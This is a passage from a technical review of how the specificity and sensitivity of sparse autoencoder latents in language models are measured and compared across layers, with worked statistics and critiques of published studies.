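Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, call this kind of test detection. They mostly use another test, fuzzing, in which some tokens in each passage are highlighted and the language model judges whether those tokens activate the latent. Simulation, an older test that needs more compute, compares predicted activation strengths with actual ones, as in the Gemini Flash study of JumpReLU latents.

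A description can score well on a balanced test set even when most of the ordinary passages it matches don't activate the latent. Suppose a description matches 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. It scores 0.90 on a balanced test set. But if the latent fires in only 1% of ordinary passages, then out of 10,000 passages, the description matches 90 that activate the latent and 990 that don't. Only about 8% of the matching passages activate it.

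### What the strongest examples hide

A label based only on a latent's strongest activations can be wrong. Heap and colleagues list a latent from a language model with random weights. Its three strongest examples all contain the word "trainers", but the word refers to people at a tennis club in one, training equipment in another and Asics shoes in the third. The automated explanation begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others". The latent probably detects the word itself, whatever it means. To check this, a researcher would need passages about coaches that don't contain the word.

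Looking only at a latent's strongest activations can also make it seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens that barely activated their Arabic latent, but 98% of those that activated it above 5.

To avoid this problem, Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's range of activations into 11 equal bands and rated examples from different bands separately. One of the researchers, who was blinded, rated 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The median rating was 12 for bands from latents and 0 for those from neurons, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Examples from stronger bands fit the proposed concept better than those from weaker bands.

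Top examples also can't reveal the cases a latent misses, such as "short" for the latent that detects words beginning with S.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Let C mean that the concept is present at a token, let a be the latent's activation there, and count the latent as firing when a exceeds a cut-off t. Then

$$\text{specificity} = P(C \mid a > t), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(a > t \mid C)$$

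These are the precision and recall from the first-letter tests. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that the latent detects. Medical researchers use "specificity" differently, to mean the share of people without a condition who test negative.

The two meanings of specificity can give very different numbers. Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens, and a latent fires on 80% of those tokens and 0.5% of the others. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it fires correctly 800 times and incorrectly 495 times, so about 62% of its firings are correct. In the medical sense, its specificity is 99.5%, because it stays off on 99.5% of the tokens without the concept.

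Raising the cut-off removes most of the errors but also many correct firings:

| Cut-off | Fires with the concept | Fires without it | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 of 1,000 | 495 of 99,000 | 62% | 80% |
| High | 400 of 1,000 | 20 of 99,000 | 95% | 40% |

The same latent is therefore 62% or 95% specific, depending on the cut-off, so a specificity figure means little without the cut-off and the sensitivity at that cut-off.

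Specificity also depends on how common the concept is. If π is the share of tokens with the concept, s is the sensitivity, and q is the rate at which the latent fires on other tokens, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) q}$$

At the low cut-off, s is 0.8 and q is 0.005. Specificity would be 99.4% on a test set where half the tokens have the concept, but about 14% if only 0.1% of tokens had it. The latent behaves the same way in both cases, so specificities for a common and a rare concept are hard to compare. The ratio s/q, which is 160 here, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on π.

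### Testing against an independent proxy

To calculate specificity, researchers need to know where the concept is present without relying on the latent. Bricken and colleagues used computational proxies, which are simple rules or statistical models that identify a concept from the text alone. For a string of text s, their score was

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

The score is positive when the string is more likely in text with the concept than in the data as a whole. Arabic script suits this method because it has its own ranges of characters in Unicode, the standard system for encoding text.

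Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. By the formula above, the latent was about 3,300 times as likely to fire on a token in Arabic script as on any other token. It also fired on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so it was specific to the script rather than to the Arabic language.

The latent was less impressive on sensitivity. It failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another Arabic-script latent fired instead. When a character was split into two tokens, it typically fired only on the second. Bricken and colleagues combined specificity and sensitivity into one number by correlating the latent's activation with the proxy over 40 million tokens. They did the same for three other latents:

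| Concept | Correlation | A likely reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The proxy misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover some of the tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another latent fires on the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent |

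A low correlation can therefore come from errors in the proxy. When the DNA latent and its proxy disagreed, the latent was usually right. The correlation for base64 is low mostly because the proxy is too broad, so it is weak evidence that the base64 latent is less specific than the others.

The main limitation is that few concepts have a usable proxy. Bricken and colleagues chose these four partly because simple sets of characters define them, and they say a proxy for a concept such as text about fantasy games would be hard to write. Good results on scripts and codes may not extend to concepts such as deception or uncertainty.

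### Grading the text on which a latent fires

For concepts without a proxy, a language model can act as the judge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which studies latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, use a graded rubric for this. The judge reads text on which the latent fires and grades how closely it fits the proposed concept, from irrelevant to a clear match. If g is the grade, the result for a band B of activation strengths is the share of firings with each grade j:

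$$P(g = j \mid a \in B)$$

Grading passages by how closely they match the concept can distinguish near misses from unrelated passages. For example, a latent for a famous bridge might also fire weakly on other bridges, or it might also fire on recipes. These are different problems, but a yes-or-no proxy would count them equally.

Averaging a latent's grades hides how they are distributed. On a scale from 0 to 3, a latent averages 2 if all its examples are loosely related to the concept (grade 2), but also if two-thirds match it perfectly (grade 3) and the rest are irrelevant (grade 0). In the second case, the latent may be polysemantic.

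A vague concept can also get high grades. If the proposed concept is "formal writing", much of the text on which a latent fires will fit, but so will much other text. Grading some passages on which the latent doesn't fire would reveal this. The rubric also needs such passages to measure sensitivity.

### Differences in mean activation

If the text already comes in labelled classes, such as languages, researchers can compare a latent's activation between them without a proxy or a judge. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, define a latent's monolinguality as its mean activation in one language minus the average of its means in the others. For language L, out of K languages,

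$$\nu^L = \mu^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu^I$$

where $\mu^L$ is the latent's mean activation over tokens in language L. Deng and colleagues used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, so differences in topic should not affect the result. They computed ν on the first 100 entries of this dataset, using autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and ranked all the latents for each language. For most languages, the top latent had a considerably higher ν than the next few.

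Averaging over the other languages can hide a strong response to one of them. Suppose a latent has a mean activation of 9 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages. Its monolinguality for French is 9 − 9/9 = 8, the same as that of a latent with a mean of 8 in French and 0 everywhere else. This happened in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish.

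ν also combines how strongly a latent fires with how often it fires. A latent that fires at 100 on 8% of French tokens has the same mean as one that fires at 8 on all of them. Neither ν nor the activations can be compared directly between layers of Gemma Scope.

Deng and colleagues compared the top latents with a single random latent, whose ν was close to zero. Some difference is inevitable, because the top latents were chosen from thousands for their high ν on the same sentences. In an experiment on mixed-language text, they had GPT-4o write sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its translation. The Spanish latents responded more to a French or Korean noun after Spanish text than to the noun alone, though less than to a Spanish noun. The latents therefore seem to respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as that of the word. A proxy that labelled each word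 by its own language would count some of these firings as errors.

### Entropy of firing rates

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measure how evenly a latent's firings are spread across languages, ignoring their strength. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language k on which the latent fires, they divide each rate by the sum of all the rates and compute the entropy:

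$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The entropy is 0 if the latent fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them.

For example, suppose a latent fires on 8% of tokens in one language and on 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.05% in three others. The rates add up to 8.2%, so the shares are about 0.976, 0.012, 0.006 and 0.006. The first contributes 0.024 to the entropy, the second 0.054, and the last two 0.031 each, for a total of about 0.14 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Four equal rates would give ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

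Unlike monolinguality, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. But it also doesn't depend on how often the latent fires overall. If all four rates were a thousand times lower, the entropy would still be 0.14, even though the latent would almost never fire in its own language.

Andrylie and colleagues therefore added two conditions. In at least one language, the latent must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. Its rate in every other language must be less than half its highest rate. The latent in the example would fail the first condition. The second condition still allows some overlap. A latent that fires on 40% of Spanish tokens and 19% of Portuguese ones would count as specific to Spanish, even though about a third of its firings would be in Portuguese if the two languages had equal amounts of text.

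With these conditions, 540 of about two million latents for the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B were specific to one of 15 languages. But a latent can have low entropy without representing the language itself. The automated labels for two of the English latents described styles of English, one conversational and the other formal or factual.

Andrylie and colleagues also tested how well the automated labels predicted when these latents fired. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall was 0.64. Both scores describe the label's predictions, so recall here is the share of examples activating a latent that fit its label, which corresponds to the latent's specificity for the labelled concept. On average, the judge found that only 64% of these examples fit. The latent may have fired wrongly on the other 36%, or the label may be too narrow.

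### Measuring sensitivity without a label

A wrong label can also make a latent look insensitive. If a latent detects the word "trainers" but is labeled "people who train others", it will seem to miss most examples of its concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by not using a label. For each latent, they collect 15 short passages that activate it: the 10 strongest and 5 sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They give these to GPT-4.1 mini, which writes 10 similar passages. The latent's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate it.

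They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But among the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, but the test doesn't identify the cause in each case.

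Some of the 82 low scores may be due to chance, because ten passages give only a rough estimate. If the ten results were independent, a latent that fires on 80% of suitable passages would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less less than 0.01% of the time, so the 23 very low scores are much harder to attribute to chance.

Some generated passages might also have failed to activate a latent because they were poor imitations of its original examples. To check, human annotators compared new passages with the originals without knowing where the new ones came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. Poor imitation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the failures.

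Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents could fire. Tian and colleagues also found lower sensitivity at larger widths in seven other sets of autoencoders, including Matryoshka ones. So a wider dictionary may contain more specific latents that each fail to fire on more examples of their concept.

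These averages exclude 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. Tian and colleagues removed any latent that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that often stopped firing when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens. The results therefore mostly concern common latents that need little context, and the remaining latents may represent their dictionary better at one width than at the other.

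### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Even a specific, well-labelled latent may reveal little about what a language model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing autoencoders for trained and random transformers. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in several versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before any training
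- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, except that the input and output word vectors kept their trained values
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents. They scored the explanations by fuzzing and used AUC to measure how well the scores separated correct from incorrect highlighting.

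In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's AUC overlapped with those of the random versions at the layers tested, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, where the trained version scored higher. This fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish trained from random weights in a one-layer model. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues checked two models using autoencoders trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results.

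The control suggests that the high scores arise because the same word still enters a random transformer as the same vector each time, and the random layers preserve enough of this regularity for an autoencoder to find it. When the word vectors changed at every occurrence, the regularity and the high scores disappeared. Latents from a random transformer can still be specific. A latent that fires only on "tasks" has a simple and correct label, even though the language model can't do anything useful with it.

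Trained models still differed from random ones in how many different tokens activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by taking each latent's strongest examples and computing the entropy of how its total activation was distributed across distinct tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has entropy 0. In random models, entropy stayed low at all depths, and latents that fired on many tokens tended to have poor explanations. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, and some latents fired on many tokens but still had accurate explanations. Such latents are better evidence of learned concepts than a high average score. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, though, because a latent that fires on unrelated words also has high entropy.

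Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these BatchTopK autoencoders had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted ones.

This restriction still lets the decoder learn a lot, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. The encoder is not restricted. Freezing the encoder's directions at random values is a stricter test, because it largely fixes what makes each latent fire. Only about 30% of the latents with frozen encoder directions scored above 0.7. Automated scores can therefore detect a severe failure to learn but are poor at detecting a milder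 one.

### Controls for a specificity claim

Researchers should choose a latent and its cut-off on one set of texts and measure the latent on another. Otherwise, a latent that happened to fit the first set will look better than it is. Andrylie and colleagues similarly selected language latents on three datasets and used them to identify languages in a fourth, with results comparable to those of fastText, a standard language classifier.

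The test texts should include near misses, which resemble the concept but aren't examples of it, because random passages are usually too easy. Almost any Arabic latent will be inactive on random English text, but testing it on Farsi, which uses a form of the Arabic script, shows whether it detects the language or the script. Near misses for base64 include hexadecimal strings, and near misses for "coaching" include the word "trainers" used for shoes. The true examples should include unusual wording and have the concept at different positions in the text, or the test will overestimate sensitivity.

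Searching a large dictionary for the best latent can also turn up latents that match the concept only by chance. Suppose a researcher has 10 pairs of sentences, with the concept present in only one sentence of each pair, and looks for latents that fire more strongly on that sentence in all 10 pairs. If an unrelated latent is equally likely to favor either sentence, it passes with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about 16 would pass by chance. Across all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with one such dictionary per layer, about 416 would.

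A simple correction is to divide the acceptable probability of any false discovery by the number of latents searched. For a 5% chance across one such dictionary, each latent's probability of a false discovery must be below about 0.000003, which requires 19 pairs. Searching all 26 layers requires 24 pairs. Alternatively, the researcher can use the 10 pairs only to choose a latent, then test that latent on new text, which requires no correction for the search.

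Testing on new text doesn't solve the whole problem, because a random direction can carry some real information about a concept. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single latent that best separated categories such as positive and negative reviews. The best latents reached an accuracy of 0.65 with frozen random encoder directions and 0.70 with a fully trained autoencoder, where guessing would give 0.50. The trained autoencoder was therefore 20 percentage points better than chance, but only 5 points better than a search through random directions. A random baseline should go through the same search as the trained autoencoder, at the same layer and with the same number of latents.

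## Comparing specificity across layers

A depth profile repeats one specificity measurement at every layer of a language model and plots the results against layer number. Researchers use these profiles to find where a model begins to represent something, such as the language of a text or the intended sense of an ambiguous word. But each point comes from a different autoencoder, so two neighbouring points can differ because the autoencoders learned different features, even if the model represents the concept equally well at both layers.

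### Building a profile

A researcher starts with labelled text, including near misses, and one autoencoder per layer, all trained on activations from the same site within the layer. They run the text through the model, encode each layer's activations with that layer's autoencoder, and score every latent with the same measure. A latent counts as specific if its score reaches a cut-off. The researcher should fix this cut-off before seeing how the results vary across layers, because trying several and keeping the one with the clearest trend can make noise look like a pattern.

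Let $s_{\ell,i}$ be the score of latent i at layer ℓ, $M_\ell$ the width of that layer's dictionary, and τ the cut-off. Three different quantities can then go on the vertical axis:

$$N_\ell = \#\{i : s_{\ell,i} \ge \tau\}, \qquad \frac{N_\ell}{M_\ell}, \qquad \max_i\, s_{\ell,i}$$

These are the number of specific latents, their share of the dictionary, and the score of the best latent. People often treat them as interchangeable, but a layer can have one excellent latent for a concept or hundreds of mediocre ones. All three also depend on width, in different ways:

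| | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of specific latents, if 1% pass | 164 | 1,311 |
| Share of the dictionary, if exactly one latent passes | 0.006% | 0.0008% |
| Best score among unrelated latents, if scores are normally distributed noise | 4.0 standard deviations above the mean | 4.5 standard deviations above the mean |

For Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope has a dictionary of 131,072 latents only at layer 12. If a researcher used it there and the 16K dictionaries at the other layers, and 1% of latents passed the specificity test at every layer, eight times as many would pass at layer 12 as at any other layer. Plotting the share of latents that pass would remove this peak. But if each layer had exactly one latent for the concept, the share at layer 12 would be an eighth of the share at other layers. The best score would also be slightly higher at layer 12, just because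 the researcher had searched more latents there.

### Where language-specific latents appear

The most detailed depth profiles are for languages. Andrylie and colleagues found their 540 language-specific latents by applying the same entropy measure and firing-rate conditions to the MLP outputs of all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Most were in the middle and late layers. They counted a latent as shared between languages if its firing rate in each of them was at least half its highest rate. Latents shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle and late layers, but those shared by nine to 15 were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

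This fits an existing account of multilingual models, in which early layers convert words into a language-independent form, middle layers work with that form, and late layers convert the result back into words of a particular language.

The autoencoders are unlikely to have created this pattern. They had the same width and k at every layer. Andrylie and colleagues also found language-specific neurons without using an autoencoder, and these neurons had a similar distribution over the layers. The trend was also similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, even though the Gemma autoencoders were trained mainly on English text and the Llama ones on a multilingual collection.

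However, the profile covers only latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in some language. At most 32 latents can be active on a token, so the firing rates of all the latents in a layer add up to at most 32, and fewer than 320 of them can exceed 10% in any one language. A latent for a French verb ending would probably fire too rarely to count. The 540 latents are about 0.026% of the two million in the dictionaries, but most of those two million could not have met the condition, so this share is a poor measure of how much of the model is devoted to particular languages.

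Deng and colleagues ranked latents only within each layer, and their monolinguality scores aren't directly comparable between layers. In Gemma Scope, dividing each score by its layer's scaling constant would make the values more comparable.

Andrylie and colleagues also multiplied the latents' directions by the matrix the model uses to score output tokens. Directions from early layers mostly favoured generic tokens, often English or from a mixture of languages, while those from later layers increasingly favoured tokens in the latent's own language. This is weaker evidence that latents become more language-specific with depth, because many layers process an early direction before the model scores tokens, so an early latent could be entirely specific to Thai without favouring Thai tokens.

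### Where language affects the output

A latent can be specific to a language without affecting which language the model writes in. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for where the output language is determined using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They used sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. At one layer, they copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, then let the model continue.

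To separate language from content, they repeated the test with the activation from a successful prompt for a different sentence. If this works as well as the activation from the matching sentence, it must supply something other than the sentence's content. They also tried the average activation over all successful prompts, and the original activation plus the average difference between activations from successful and unsuccessful prompts.

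In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patching had little effect before layer 15. The output then switched to English in tests where the successful prompt asked for English and the other prompt asked for a different language. The chrF++ score measures the output's overlap in characters and words with the correct English translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between layers 15 and 16, it rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the matching sentence's activation and from 7.8 to 28.5 with another sentence's, so the content of the sentence made no measurable difference at this stage.

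Content began to matter one layer later. When both prompts asked for the same language, the matching activation outperformed an activation from another sentence by 0.43 points at layer 16 and by 4.43 points at layer 17. The change was clearer on a reading-comprehension test with four answer options, where accuracy with the matching activation rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with an activation from another question stayed near the chance level of 0.25. For most target languages other than English, the output language first changed at layers 22 to 24.

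Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | Layer 16 (47% of depth) | Layer 18 (56%) | Layer 13 (41%) |
| Content | Layer 17 (50%) | Layer 19 (59%) | Layer 14 (44%) |
| Choice between closely related languages | Layer 24 (71%) | Layer 28 (88%) | Layer 24 (75%) |
| Reconstruction fidelity of the autoencoders | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

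In Llama, the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, so its stages are less distinct. Fidelity is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error's length to the activation's length. The Llama autoencoders had a fidelity of 0.26, meaning the error was 74% as long as the activation, so they could not support a useful test of individual latents.

For Gemma, the researchers used Gemma Scope 2 to test whether a few latents could account for these effects. They took the average difference between successful and unsuccessful prompts at each layer and measured how much of it the decoder directions of the 50 most relevant latents could reproduce. These directions reproduced 80% at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch to English takes place, before rising to 76% at layer 17. Fifty random directions in this model's residual stream would reproduce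 only about 2%, so the latents at layers 15 and 16 capture part of the English direction, but less than those at layers 13 and 17.

Interventions supported the same conclusion. Patching in the matching or average activation at the layer where the switch begins, or adding the average difference there, switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English. Removing latents for the original language, adding latents for English, or doing both left the share of English outputs at its normal 0% to 5%.

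The result was reversed for the choice between closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. At layers 24 and 25, 50 latents reproduced 91% to 95% of the difference, yet changing them had almost no effect on the output language. Patching in the whole activation at this point also changed only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% normally. The information that decides between the two languages may be at other token positions.

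Counting language-specific latents at each layer could therefore lead a reader to pick layer 24 and overlook layer 16, where a change at the last token has by far the larger effect on language. The latents are still useful, however. The researchers took the latents active on fewer than 90% of successful prompts and removed their contribution from the patched activation. This raised the translation score by 4.60 points at layer 16 but lowered it by 3.58 at layer 17 and 18.48 at layer 28. Removing the same amount through randomly chosen latents gave a lower score at every layer. The latents that varied from sentence to sentence thus became useful at layer 17, where patching first transferred content.

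### Words and their meanings

Whether latents become more specific with depth also depends on the kind of specificity being measured. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested specificity to word senses, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as with a "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth, and different meanings in the other half, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer "space". For each pair, they checked whether the same latent was the most active one on the word in both sentences.

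Minegishi and colleagues define specificity as the share of different-meaning pairs in which the most active latents differ. This is closer to the medical meaning of specificity than to precision. In autoencoders trained on the layers of GPT-2 small, the score began to rise around layer 6 and was generally higher in deeper layers. They conclude that the model resolves the meanings of ambiguous words gradually. Some latents fit this interpretation. The most active latent for the astronaut sentence raised the scores of output tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the one for the sentence about the gap between teeth raised those of "Layout" and "occupied".

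However, the specificity score also rises if the most active latent becomes less consistent for any reason. If it differed in 40% of pairs at one layer and 70% at another, regardless of meaning, specificity would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, even though the latents would contain no information about the word's sense. The researchers calculated that an autoencoder activating latents at random would have a specificity of almost 1 and a recall (the share of same-meaning pairs that activate the same latent) of almost 0. They therefore recommend looking at several measures together.

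Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the test classifies correctly, is a safer choice because random latents would score 0.5. Between layers 4 and 6, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.64 for dictionaries with 24,576 latents, and recall for ReLU autoencoders fell from 0.90 to 0.81. So the latents didn't become better overall at distinguishing senses, at least between these two layers. L0 and reconstruction error also rose with depth, and having more active latents might make the strongest one less consistent. The higher specificity of attention outputs at layer 4 is also ambiguous, because their F1 score was lower than at the other two sites.

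The test may also fail for some models. A published autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B had an accuracy of 0.52, barely above chance. A comparison of such scores across layers would be mostly noise.

Latents can instead be specific to a word itself, regardless of its meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured this from the weights, without running the model on any text. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that scores output tokens, which gives the tokens the latent makes more likely. They also multiplied its encoder direction by the vectors that represent input tokens, which gives the tokens that tend to activate it. A latent passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One latent that passed, at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, had "freezer", "ice"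 and "chilled" among its top tokens.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, an average of 24% and 26% of latents, respectively, passed the output test. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share started near zero and rose to more than 50% in the last layer. Taken alone, these results would suggest that early latents are tied to particular tokens in Gemma but not in Llama.

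The input test changes this conclusion. In Llama, the share of latents that passed it was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Llama's input and output results together look much like Gemma's U-shape, with latents for input tokens in the early layers and latents for output tokens in the late ones. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to their token vectors. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a latent that detects an input token tends to pass the output test as well, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has a separate set for each. This explanation is plausible, but the two model families and their autoencoders differ in other ways, so a comparison of three models can't establish it.

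The researchers set the cut-offs for each test at the median values of one layer in each model, about two-thirds of the way through for the output test and near the start for the input test. They applied the same cut-offs to all other layers. The percentage of features that pass depends heavily on the cut-offs, but the shape of the profile across layers doesn't. When the researchers moved the cut-offs anywhere from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the output profiles had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the originals. The input profiles were less stable, with correlations as low as 0.72.

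They also checked the output test by setting latents to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the text that activated each latent most strongly. In 88% to 100% of pairs, zeroing the latent that had passed the test changed the score of its top token more than zeroing the matched latent that had failed. This confirms that the latents affect the tokens they are tied to, but it can't confirm the input test, which concerns what activates a latent.

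These findings are compatible with the rise in sense specificity in GPT-2, and with Heap and colleagues' finding that latents in trained models respond to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. A latent for outer space should fire on "shuttle" and "orbit" as well as "space", and a good latent for Spanish fires on thousands of different words. Because a latent can become more specific to a meaning while becoming less specific to a word, no single trend across layers can describe specificity in general.

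Architecture can also affect a profile in ways unrelated to any concept. Liu and Deng used the weights to estimate how latents would steer the next layer's attention. In Gemma 2, the number of latents specialising in this rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and to the full text. The pattern was absent in Llama 3.1 8B, which does not alternate in this way.

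### Dictionaries that fit some layers better than others

Sparse autoencoders with the same width and a similar L0 can still differ in quality across layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used the 16K Gemma Scope autoencoder with an L0 closest to 100 at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. On their prompts, the fraction of variance unexplained ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. The best latent for a concept may well look less specific at layer 22 because the reconstruction misses about half of the variance there, even if the concept is equally easy to detect at both layers.

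Their study measures specificity by the effect of latents on several tasks: addition, evaluating logical expressions, identifying which person in a sentence receives an object, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each example, they estimated how much every latent influenced the answer and kept the top 10% of those with an estimate. A task's circuit consisted of the latents kept for at least half of its examples, an average of 226 latents. They then set these latents to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the others.

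Zeroing a task's own circuit of latents removed an average of 28.3 percentage points more of the task's baseline accuracy than zeroing another task's circuit did. The gap was 29.7 points for circuits of individual neurons and about zero for circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs. Latents were therefore about as specific to tasks as neurons, although the latent circuits had only a tenth as many units. These circuits were spread over all 26 layers, so the results don't show which layers have the most task-specific latents. In tests on three tasks, using wider dictionaries of 65,536 latents made little difference to the overlap between examples.

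When the researchers zeroed latents, they kept each layer's reconstruction error vector unchanged in the computation, so any task information in it could still reach later layers. A layer with a large error could seem to have less important latents for this reason alone.

The labelled text also needs variety. In the task about who receives an object, zeroing the 256 latents shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each example's own top latents greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represented the sentence template, while the latents that picked out the right name varied from example to example. If all the text uses a single template, a search for task-specific latents could find latents for the template instead of the task at every layer.

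Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning raises a similar problem. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed its activations through Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders trained on the original chat model. The table gives the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training on 2,000 examples from MultiNLI, a logical-inference dataset. It also gives the average cosine similarity between latent activations before and after this training, using dictionaries of 262,144 latents.

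| | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Latent activations | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

The latents changed far more than the activations, especially at layer 22. Mathematics and safety training produced a similar contrast, with latent similarities of about 0.71 at layer 22. Chopra argues that the contrast reflects a real change in the model, because the autoencoder's weights stayed the same.

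The model did change, but the latent similarities may exaggerate how much more it changed at layer 22 than at layer 7. A high cosine similarity between activations can hide a large difference if one direction dominates both. The vectors (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) have a similarity of 0.96, although they share only their first entry. Delisle and Tan found dominant directions in the activations that Gemma Scope 2 encodes, and the strength of such directions can vary with depth. The activations themselves also moved more at layer 22. The part of the new activation at right angles to the old one was about 29% as large as the part along it, compared with 9% at layer 7. To get a baseline for each layer, one could change the original activations by the same amounts in random directions and measure how far latent similarity falls.

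Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers disproportionately. In one analysis of safety training, he found three directions of change at layer 7 and one at layer 22 that switched unusually many latents on or off. But he defined "unusually many" as more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for that layer, so the same effect could count as unusual at one layer but not at another. The similarity scores don't support his claim either. At layer 7, latent similarity was 0.898 after safety training, slightly higher than after training on mathematics (0.894) or inference (0.874).

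### Other causes of false profiles

Differences in L0 can change how many latents can pass a test. If a latent must fire on at least 10% of a language's tokens, at most 600 latents can qualify at a layer where an average of 60 are active on that language, and at most 1,200 where 120 are active. A low L0 can also make latents mix correlated features, which may lower the best score. Training every layer with the same sparsity coefficient doesn't equalize L0, which rose with depth in the GPT-2 experiments on word senses.

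Dead latents reduce a dictionary's effective width. If 1% of live latents are specific at every layer, a 16K dictionary has 147 specific latents when 10% of its latents are dead, and 82 when half are dead. Plotting specific latents as a share of live latents would remove this drop. But if training failed badly at one layer, the few live latents there may not be typical, so researchers should also report the number of live latents.

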